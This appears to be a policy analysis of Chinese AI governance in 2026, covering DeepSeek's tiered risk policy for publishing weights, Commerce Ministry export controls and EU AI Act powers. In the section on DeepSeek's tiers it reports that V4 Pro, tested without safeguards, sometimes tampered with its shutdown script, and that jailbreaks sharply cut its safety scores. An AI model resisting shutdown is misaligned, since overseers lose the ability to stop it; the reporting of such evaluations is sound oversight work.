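DeepSeek's own risk policy sorts releases into tiers, and the Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with several companies.

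Regulators and foreign testers often have little time to try a model online and object before its weights are published. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early, which left them eleven days. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu itself created a gap of two weeks. Longer delays cost money, since developers quickly lose interest in a model and competitors constantly release new ones.

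Testers also have to anticipate how others will improve a model after its publication. The preview version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, and the official version of August 2026 scored 62.7. People who download a model can train it further too, though usually with less skill and money than DeepSeek has. Testers who find no dangerous ability in a model can't rule out one appearing later, so a careful limit on publication would need a safety margin.

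Chinese regulators may lack a clear legal basis for controlling the release of model weights. Companies must file with regulators when they offer services to the mainland public, and it is doubtful whether uploading weights to a foreign platform counts as such a service. In practice, most of the big developers also run a chatbot in China, so the Cyberspace Administration is likely to see the model or a closely related one. An international inspector would not have that opportunity. To stop a dangerous release, the inspector would need access to unreleased models and the power to delay a launch, which is far more than Beijing has shown any sign of accepting.

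### Testing without the developer's permission

Open weights also make oversight easier, because anyone can download and examine a published model without permission from the developer or the Chinese government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main AI testing body, has evaluated DeepSeek's models. That evaluation counts as external oversight of a Chinese developer under the definition used here, and it required no treaty. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the center's finding that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than their developers report.

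Fu Hongyu, who heads AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, has argued that openness brings its own controls because many people look for flaws and publish what they find. Fu therefore thinks regulators should treat open models more lightly than closed ones, though still according to risk. Alibaba has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Fu's point about finding flaws is sound.

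Published weights also let outside testers measure a model's internal activity, retrain it to see what abilities the safeguards were hiding, and repeat a test thousands of times without the company knowing. With ByteDance's closed Doubao models, testers can only send requests, and ByteDance can refuse them an account. Triolo considers four things necessary for a serious evaluation. Published weights provide two of them, the model's architecture and data on its internal activity, but not the training infrastructure or the copies saved during training.

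The difference between publishing weights and admitting inspectors matters especially for DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that American rules bar from sale to China. Published weights do not reveal which chips a company has, but an inspector in a data centre could see them at once. A company may therefore be willing to let foreigners examine its finished models and still have strong reasons to keep them out of its data centres.

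The main weakness of testing published weights is that the tests come after release. In the example of the water utilities, an American tester could well discover the ability within days of publication, and the utilities could start fixing the vulnerabilities in their systems, but attackers would already have the weights. Independent tests could not prevent the release, but they would help everyone prepare for the damage. They might also shame the developer into more caution next time, which has some value in a country where few developers publish test results at launch.

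## DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page document on its website explaining, for the first time, when it would not publish a model's weights. Until then the company had disclosed little about safety. In September 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for extreme risks, but no details of the evaluation came out. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the accompanying documentation for not mentioning any pre-release safety tests.

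The new document summarises an internal policy on "systemic risk". On 4 December the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that the file had already disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency page. The terms remain public because users had saved copies and journalists had described the contents in detail. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy, is revising it or has only moved the file.

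### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek covers harms that could follow from powerful abilities with both good and bad uses, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). It looks at four areas:

- *Cyberattacks:* whether a model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- *Chemical and biological harm:* whether it makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release or use.
- *Harmful manipulation:* whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway people who take very consequential decisions.
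- *Loss of control:* whether people might no longer be able to steer, change or shut down a model. This includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may rarely do so. DeepSeek records how severe and how likely each harm is, and how uncertain the estimate is. It also records what the model adds to existing dangers and how these additions accumulate. Zhidx (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest account of the method in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

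DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish its weights. It also promises to test any model whose weights it wants to publish, in all four areas, with its server-side filters switched off, because downloaded weights come without those filters.

The size of the difference is known for one model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out a week before the policy and covers the version of V4 Pro released in August. When Concordia AI attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Without those safeguards, the model also sometimes tampered with the script meant to shut it down, although it often seemed to recognise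 this kind of test.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest rival models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, then uses the comparison to assign it a tier (L1, L2 or L3) in each risk area. Beijing News (2026) stresses in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that a model's overall ranking does not affect its tiers.

- *L1, weaker than the best open model.* After the usual assessment, DeepSeek may offer the model online and publish its weights.
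- *L2, level with or above the best open model but below the closed leaders.* DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to a red line. It must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release, complete the tests without filters and consider a release in stages. The company's ethics committee must explicitly approve.
- *L3, level with or above the closed leaders.* DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin and the company has recorded that margin internally. The committee must approve here too.

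If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It can then pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may join when necessary (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026). The people who build and sell the models therefore sit on the body that can stop a release. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models organisationally independent of those that release them, which helps a little, but both work for the same management.

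### Where the red lines come from

The tiers only compare a model with its rivals. For a fixed limit, DeepSeek refers to the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to the one that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. According to Guancha, DeepSeek adopts five red lines across its four areas. Chemical and biological weapons probably have one each, since Concordia AI tested V4 Pro in those two fields separately.

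A red line in this framework combines the environment in which a model runs, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the same analysis with version 1.0 and added "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings below the intolerable level.

The same model might therefore stay well short of a red line on DeepSeek's monitored servers but cross it on a criminal group's machines, so DeepSeek can reasonably approve a model for its API and refuse to publish the weights.

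DeepSeek took its definition of intolerable risk from a state-backed Chinese laboratory and a Chinese safety organisation. Beijing would find such red lines easier to endorse than any from the British or American government.

### A worked example

The table below gives invented scores for a hypothetical new DeepSeek model that is weak in biology but as good as the leading closed models at cyberattacks. The table has one test per area, but DeepSeek would use many.

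| Area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 81 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 30 | L1 |

The low score in biology does not offset the high one in cyberattacks. Because nobody can publish only the harmless part of a model's weights, the strictest tier assigned in any area determines how the whole model is handled.

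DeepSeek may still offer the model online if it judges that filters and monitoring reduce the risk enough. It may publish the weights only if the analysis shows a sufficient margin below the red line for cyberattacks, the model meets the L2 conditions on manipulation, and the committee agrees. DeepSeek could try to train the cyber abilities out of the model. If the cyberattack score then fell to 55, the risk level for cyberattacks would drop to L1, but the committee would still have to approve the release because of the manipulation risk.

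Suppose Moonshot publishes a model six months later that scores 85 on cyberattacks. DeepSeek's original model, still at 81, would drop from L3 to L1 in that area without becoming any safer. This has some logic, because criminals could already download a more capable model. But it means that the least cautious developer sets the standard for the others, and two companies with this policy could push each other's limits up. DeepSeek's record of accumulated risk might reveal the problem, though it is unclear how much weight the committee would give it.

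The threshold for the L3 tier also rises whenever American developers release stronger closed models. If they stopped at an agreed limit, DeepSeek could catch up and would then have to justify every open release at that level. The American companies would lose much less, since they already keep their best models closed.

The policy would have restricted very little so far. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five fields it tested. The model could help a user find and exploit security flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. On those results, V4 Pro would probably count as L1 in every field, so the policy would allow its release. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3, which has strong cyber scores, has also raised the level that a DeepSeek model must reach before the stricter rules apply.

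### What has changed since 2024

The AIIA commitments, which DeepSeek signed in December 2024, did not require it to withhold anything. Its 2026 policy names the dangers, sets conditions under which model weights stay private, and gives a specific body the power to refuse a release.

The policy resembles the Seoul commitments in some respects, although DeepSeek never signed them. Both cover severe risks, limits and a decision not to release a model. The three Chinese companies that did sign seem to have published nothing comparable, so signing has been a poor predictor of which Chinese companies would write a framework.

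The policy still falls short of the Seoul commitments in two ways. First, those commitments also cover a model's development, while DeepSeek's tiers apply only when it wants to release a model. Second, the two channels do not include use inside the company. That is a weakness for loss of control, because a model that improves other AI systems could cause trouble in DeepSeek's own data centres long before anyone proposes to release it. DeepSeek does say the policy covers a model's whole life cycle, and it promises to protect unreleased weights against theft.

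The limits are also vague. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, asks companies for "clear and measurable thresholds". DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Numerical limits would let outsiders show that a company had broken its word, although a developer could still choose an easy test.

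### What outsiders cannot check

DeepSeek has made one promise that anyone can check, which is to publish a model card with every new general-purpose model. A missing or empty card would be obvious as soon as the model came out. The card will confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy and list the risk areas. It will also summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release.

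Much else stays inside the company:

- *The safety margin.* DeepSeek records the margin internally and has not committed itself to publishing the full analysis. Nobody outside can tell whether "sufficient" means a wide gap or a narrow one.
- *The tier in doubtful cases.* A model may beat a rival on one cyber test and lose on another. The company's own experts decide which result counts.
- *The committee's decisions.* Outsiders may see that DeepSeek published a model, but not whether the safety team objected and lost.
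- *Models that never appear.* If DeepSeek withholds a model, it need not disclose what the tests found. It could also cite safety when it really wants to sell access to its best model.
- *Timing.* An outsider can repeat a test without filters after the release, but cannot confirm that DeepSeek ran it beforehand.

Concordia AI's evaluation has come closest to an independent check. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no opportunity to revise or veto the findings. Assuming the Chinese state does not control Concordia AI, the evaluation is a modest form of external oversight. But DeepSeek chose and paid Concordia AI, which had co-written the framework behind the company's red lines. Concordia AI tested the model through the API, without access to the training process, and published its results more than three months after the release, which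 it had no power to delay. DeepSeek may hire Concordia AI again for its next model, or it may not hire an evaluator at all.

Chinese journalists have doubts too. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) asks whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Zhidx asks how DeepSeek intends to quantify the margin.

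### Why limit openness now?

DeepSeek became famous for its open weights, and it repeats in the policy that it will keep releasing them and does not regard openness itself as a risk. No public evidence shows who proposed the policy or why, so one can only compare the likely motives with what is known.

*State pressure.* In the Commerce Ministry's talks about limits on advanced models, a company that already has its own tiers can argue that it needs no stricter ones. DeepSeek's defence of openness would suit that argument. The company says open weights let researchers inspect a model, keep data under the user's control and help defenders who do not want to depend on a single provider. Officials had also become more worried. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi warned about the pace of AI in the same July speech in which he praised open source. In September,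 Concordia AI's newsletter noted that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

However, as Webster pointed out in August 2026 in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, observers have predicted a forced end to open releases since R1, and the releases have continued. There is no report that a ministry ordered the policy. The file could have been removed because an official objected, or equally because somebody at DeepSeek found a mistake.

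A European company that runs V4 Pro on its own servers has to supply the filters itself. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) treats Concordia AI's results as a question for such companies. They would recognise DeepSeek's vocabulary, because "systemic risk" is the term in EU law and the EU code singles out nearly the same four dangers. The choice of evaluator also suits them, since the European AI Office had invited Concordia AI to a workshop on the requirements for external evaluators.

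However, the strictest tier would hurt DeepSeek abroad. A bank that chose DeepSeek to keep its data at home would not get the best model if DeepSeek offered that model only through its own servers. Customers subject to European rules may still need to run their own tests, as ChinaTechNews points out. Foreign demand can explain the model cards and the outside evaluation better than it explains a limit on publication.

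*New investors.* DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July, but the talks evidently resumed. Yicai reported in a headline on 19 November that 31 investors were in a round of about 100 billion yuan, with a question mark after the amount, and that Liang Wenfeng was still in control. Investors might like DeepSeek to have a respectable reason to keep its best models closed and sell access to them, and a published policy can also reassure them. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said in DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk reports partly to support fundraising, whereas Chinese companies have tended to keep quiet for fear of damaging confidence.

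The timing fits only loosely. If the headline is right, the investors had come forward two weeks before the policy appeared, and a founder who keeps control does not have to give them a policy. Liang had also told investors earlier in the year that openness had not left DeepSeek worse off. He may since have changed his mind about openness for the very best models, but there is no sign of that.

DeepSeek was probably concerned about the risk, since a company that only wanted a good headline would hardly have paid for an evaluation it could not veto and then accepted publication of unflattering results. Its promise to test without filters is also demanding, because such a test shows a model at its worst. Other companies were also concerned. Zhipu had delayed the GLM-5.3 weights in August, and Moonshot had restricted offensive cyber use of Kimi by late October. On 30 November Anthropic's chief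 executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic postponed training of its next model from November to January.

Concern and state pressure probably explain the policy better than the other two motives. They are hard to separate, since a company that sees a danger in its models will also expect the government to see it. The policy barely constrained DeepSeek when it appeared, because the company's best model would have passed. DeepSeek's sincerity will be easier to judge when it has a model in L3 that competitors would publish and customers want to download.

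## The Commerce Ministry's plans to control exports of advanced models

DeepSeek's policy lets the company decide what to do about a dangerous model. Since mid-2026 the Commerce Ministry has been preparing export rules that would give the state a say in that decision.

### The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu

In June and early July 2026 the ministry met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and officials from the NDRC attended. Reuters reported the meetings, citing three anonymous sources, in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the sources said the talks covered limits on both closed and more open models.

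One source also said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. These two ideas are less certain because no other source mentioned them. Two sources said officials were still discussing the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish when or whether the limits would be imposed. Neither the two government bodies nor the companies answered its questions.

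The talks were a marked change, because Beijing had until then mostly encouraged open release, both for its own reasons and for the companies' commercial ones. Cheung and Wang point out that a ministry, bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run the model offline on classified data, and no provider can cut off its access. They also quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

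Two events had made Chinese officials more protective. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws by itself, and gave access only to selected American organisations. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. Washington later lifted the controls on the version for the general public.

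The other event was the sale of Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least 2 billion dollars. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the NDRC's investment review office ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, 荣 (2026) sees the case as an important push towards formal export controls on AI. New State Council rules on investment abroad, in force since 1 July, deal with companies that move their people and shares out of China. A list of the technologies that should stay was still missing.

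### Notice No. 48

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft of that list on 16 October 2026. Their joint notice No. 48 (商务部 [Commerce Ministry], 2026) would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), and the rest concern biomedicine and solar panels. The public could comment until 15 November, including on the technical limits and exceptions.

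The catalogue changes are therefore only a draft, and the ministries set no date for the final version. The second half of the notice took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue applies, a company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies, and this includes exports already under way. Registration is compulsory in four situations:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
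- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever controls the owner, changes to a foreign party.
- The ministry explicitly asks for registration in some other case.

The rule on foreign control would cover a sale like that of Manus. In each case the company reports the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the approximate price. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The notice does not provide for officials to approve or refuse exports, so for now the ministry is only collecting information.

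On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) overstates this registration by treating it as an approval. The announcement does help settle whether the notice covers publishing weights, which is not among its four situations. An open licence allows anyone abroad to use the technology, and the two companies evidently registered on that basis.

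### Which models the draft would cover

The notice itself has no thresholds. The ministries put them in an annex, which 荣 describes in some detail. A large model would need an export licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication.)
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

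财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report on the website of the business magazine Caixin, also gives the limit of 2 trillion parameters. 荣 is the only source for the other two conditions.

By that account, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, so it would meet the condition on abilities. Companies could easily get around a parameter limit by training a slightly smaller model. A ranking would be harder to avoid, although 荣 does not say whose ranking would count. Only the developer knows exactly how much computation it used, so the condition on computation depends on honest reporting.

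The ministries would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and require a licence for those trained on the less sensitive "important data". A further ban would cover high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The English-language Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the bans in similar terms.

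The limits for other agents are unusually precise. An agent would need a licence if it can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete the steps with 90 per cent success. A system of 60 or more agents working together could also need one, as could an agent that chooses correctly among 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time. Anyone can compare these limits with a test result, unlike DeepSeek's "sufficient" safety margin, but the accuracy figures mean little until the ministries name the test.

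Two items on the list concern cyberattacks. The ministries would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export AI that helps find vulnerabilities. In a Q&A that CCTV published the same day, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The spokesperson also mentioned the danger from "non-state actors" and the need to keep AI under human control. Foreign governments have the same worries. The experts in Global Times put more weight on preventing the outflow of core technologies. The limits on model size and ranking fit that aim better than they fit safety, because size alone does not determine how dangerous a model is.

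It is unclear how the cyber items would apply to a general-purpose model. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding flaws, seven weeks before the notice, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposed controls alongside that release. The draft would not affect those weights because they are already public. If the ministries mean only specialised hacking tools, these items would not affect a successor to GLM-5.3 either. If they mean any model that can do the same things, Zhipu could need a licence to export the successor, or be unable to export it at all if it writes malicious code well enough. This broader reading would make the draft a real limit on open weights, and the spokesperson did not address it.

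### Publishing weights under the draft

Social media users soon claimed that companies would get licences for open releases almost automatically, which was largely right. The main text of the notice only exempts technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers. For future releases, the spokesperson said that companies publishing AI technology openly could use automatic licences, which would "basically" let them export as soon as they file. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the same explanation that evening, so it is evidently official policy, but the ministry could still change it in the final text.

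The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches users abroad:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | No control |
| Small version running on a user's own device | No control |
| Weights already public | No control |
| Weights published in future | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
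| Installation on other servers abroad | Licence |
| Sale of the technology to a foreign company | Licence |

The ministries would therefore be strictest with a closed model that a company provides to one foreign customer, and very lenient with weights that it publishes. This makes some sense for protecting commercial secrets, since a published model contains few. It is an odd way to prevent misuse, though, because a criminal group can download a published model, while a single customer can be identified.

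A US rule issued in January 2025 drew a similar line. It would have required exporters to get a licence for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for published weights. Washington rescinded the rule before it took effect, and Cheung and Wang note that the United States now has no legal tool for controlling weights. The Chinese draft would give China such a tool if the ministries adopt it.

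Even if the ministry never refuses an automatic licence, requiring one would settle the doubt about regulators' power over uploads to foreign platforms. Once publication counts as an export that needs a licence, the ministry can stop granting licences automatically for a certain kind of model without writing a new law. The spokesperson also promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops, and gave the example of removing outdated technologies, but officials can also add new ones.

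### Chen Bing's tiers and Huang Li's negative list

Chinese scholars had proposed much stricter rules for open models. At the Supreme People's Court discussion in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only file it with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment.
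3. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled circle.

Huang Li, whose research a major state fund supports, wants a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

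Taken literally, Huang's rule on vulnerabilities would have stopped GLM-5.3 and probably most strong coding models, since a model that can repair software can usually find its flaws too. Chen's tiers are more workable, but Cheung and Wang's summary of them doesn't define "frontier", and somebody would have to carry out the assessments. Both proposals are based on what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its importance to the state, while the October draft is based mainly on size, rank and data.

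The largest difference concerns frontier models with open weights. Chen would have the state assess such a model before its release, whereas the October draft would have the developer file a form. The ministries adopted the scholars' idea of sorting technologies into classes but left out the review that would give the classes practical effect. DeepSeek's own policy, which requires a committee to approve the release of strong models, is stricter than the draft.

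### Has Beijing decided?

In August, two months before the notice, observers already disagreed about where Beijing was heading. Cheung and Wang argued in a piece for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, that Beijing was "converging" on tiered control. They cited the scholars, the ministry's meetings with companies, and Yuyuan Tantian, which by late July was explaining the logic of tiers to a national audience. They also acknowledged that legal scholars and party media were still discussing the system and that no legislation contained it.

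Webster, of Stanford University, thought Beijing was embracing both open models and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. The best evidence was the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Chinese officials could certainly have stopped, by legal means or otherwise. Webster concluded that officials did not regard any of these models as an unacceptable risk. He also warned against treating their restraint as a puzzle, because that assumes they should have acted as outsiders expected.

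The October draft supports Cheung and Wang's view of the form controls would take. The ministries chose classes and numerical thresholds, and went from a meeting with companies to a public draft in about four months. Webster's reading fits better on the question that matters most for open weights, because the ministry created a way to block releases but announced at the same time that it would allow them. Nobody has yet said publicly what capabilities would lead the ministry to refuse a release.

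Companies that wanted a clear answer did not get one, but they did get time. All weights published before the catalogue takes effect are exempt, which gives developers a reason to release early. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all published the weights of leading models within weeks of the early-summer meetings. Competition between the three companies explains the timing at least as well as the exemption does, and Zhipu would probably not have delayed GLM-5.3 if it had been trying to publish before the catalogue took effect.

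### The test of Kimi K3 and what would tip the balance

An analysis by the American and British governments helps explain why Chinese officials might have tolerated the summer's releases. Webster cites its finding that the best recent Chinese models were significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber abilities. An attacker backed by a wealthy state would therefore gain little from them. The analysis also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had presented only a month before Webster wrote, did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Webster infers that Chinese models already carry a real risk of misuse, though apparently not enough for Beijing to act.

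Webster considers several things that could change Beijing's mind. He doubts that dissidents with open models would do it, since the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. The other triggers he discusses are more plausible:

- *A serious cyberattack.* If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, foreign governments would blame China, much as they did over Covid. But ability alone would probably not be enough. Officials would have to believe in an attacker who has the skill, the money and the wish to attack China, and lacks only a better model.
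- *A biological or chemical threat.* A demonstration in a laboratory that a model can help to create a new pathogen might alarm the leadership. Officials could still prefer other remedies, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.
- *An accident abroad.* Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans, being ahead, would probably meet loss of control or other surprises first. Beijing could then block its own companies' next releases.

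The last point depends on China staying behind. Webster, citing the consensus in Silicon Valley, put the gap at roughly six months. Three days before his article appeared, Zhipu presented GLM-5.3, which by the company's figures had already closed the gap in finding flaws. If those figures are right, China no longer gets early warning in that field.

Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, said in July that China "may make the same calculation as the US" once its open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). That has not happened so far. GLM-5.3 was released publicly, and the ministry's October draft would allow the release of a similar model unless officials interpret the cyber items broadly.

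### Traces of company influence

No company has publicly opposed the plans, and there are signs that companies helped to shape them. The spokesperson said the ministries had "fully" heard the main companies' views before publishing the draft, and had asked research institutes and industry bodies for assessments. The spokesperson did not name any of these groups or say what they had wanted.

In July, officials were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed. The October draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, which is how ByteDance and most other companies reach foreign users, and allows open release with almost no formalities. The notice does not include the proposed offence of leaking AI technology or the restriction on investors, though either could appear in other legislation.

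These changes match what the companies would have asked for, but they also fit the Chinese state's own hope of spreading Chinese models among developing countries. The July report relies on unnamed people who described early ideas, some of which officials may never have taken seriously. The case for company influence is therefore weaker here than for the 2023 generative AI measures, where two published texts exist. Once the ministries adopt the final catalogue, anyone will be able to check which limits changed after the consultation.

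Companies that want to sell themselves, or a closed model, to a foreign buyer have the most reason to object. Baidu could still offer ERNIE 5.0 abroad through an API, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign bank's machines. Founders and early investors lose more, because selling a company to an American group, as Manus tried to do, would now be very difficult. Developers with open weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, would face little more than some paperwork.

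### What export licences would mean for foreign testers

The catalogue would be binding, unlike the promises that Chinese companies have signed. The Commerce Ministry would write the limits, receive the companies' declarations and decide on the licences, and the notice does not provide for publishing any of this, so the catalogue would not amount to external oversight.

Little would change at first for tests of finished models, since the American and British governments could repeat their analysis of Kimi K3 under the October draft. They could not do the same for a model in Chen's top tier if Beijing kept its weights within a closed circle and also barred foreigners from its online service.

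Deeper inspection by foreign testers would become harder. If Alibaba wanted the British government's testers to examine an unreleased model with 3 trillion parameters, it would have to send them a copy, and installing a restricted model on someone else's servers abroad requires a licence. The spokesperson listed several activities that qualify for automatic licences, including joint research with foreign resources and work on international standards, but not safety testing by a foreign government. If the model had been trained on core data, Alibaba could not send it at all.

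The testers could instead travel to China and work on Alibaba's machines. The spokesperson said the deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country, so a visit might not count as an export, but taking detailed notes on the model's architecture home to London might. If officials also revived the idea of treating leaks as a national security offence, an engineer would need to be very sure of the rules before answering an inspector's questions. A company that did not want inspectors could cite the law as a reason to refuse them.

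The ministry has offered members of WAICO, the organisation that China launched in Shanghai, "more convenience and support" for technology exports that serve training, sharing and joint rule-making. A tester from a member country might therefore get access, in a setting where China has the most influence, to a model that Beijing would refuse to the British.

The licences could also support an international agreement. If Beijing and Washington agreed that nobody should publish models above a certain level of cyber ability, the Commerce Ministry would have a legal means of holding Chinese developers to it. Other governments could see whether forbidden weights appeared on Hugging Face, but they would have to rely on the ministry to tell them what Chinese companies had built and not published.

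## Foreign rules and restrictions that Chinese companies meet abroad

Foreign testers may soon need a Chinese export licence to run the most advanced Chinese models on their own machines. Foreign governments have leverage too, because they decide who may sell in their markets. A Chinese company that wants European customers might accept external oversight in practice by letting European officials check its models, even if Beijing never signs a treaty on inspections. The European Union has had the legal power to demand such checks since August 2026. The United States has mostly shut Chinese companies out, with little regard for how carefully they test their models.

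### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) sets out. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, unless the developer can show that it poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. China's draft export rules reportedly have a limit ten times as high. The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

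- notify the Commission within two weeks;
- test the model, including by attacking it;
- assess and reduce the risks, among them cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU agreed to delay its separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and on AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

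In August 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai explained the new powers article by article. The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrections or the model's removal from the market (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

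The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). DeepSeek's founder hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026. Three per cent of 300 million dollars is 9 million, so DeepSeek's maximum would be 15 million euros. Alibaba, with annual revenue of well over 100 billion dollars, could owe more than 3 billion. It also runs data centres in Germany, whereas DeepSeek has little in Europe that officials could reach. The threat is therefore far greater for the large internet groups than for the start-ups.

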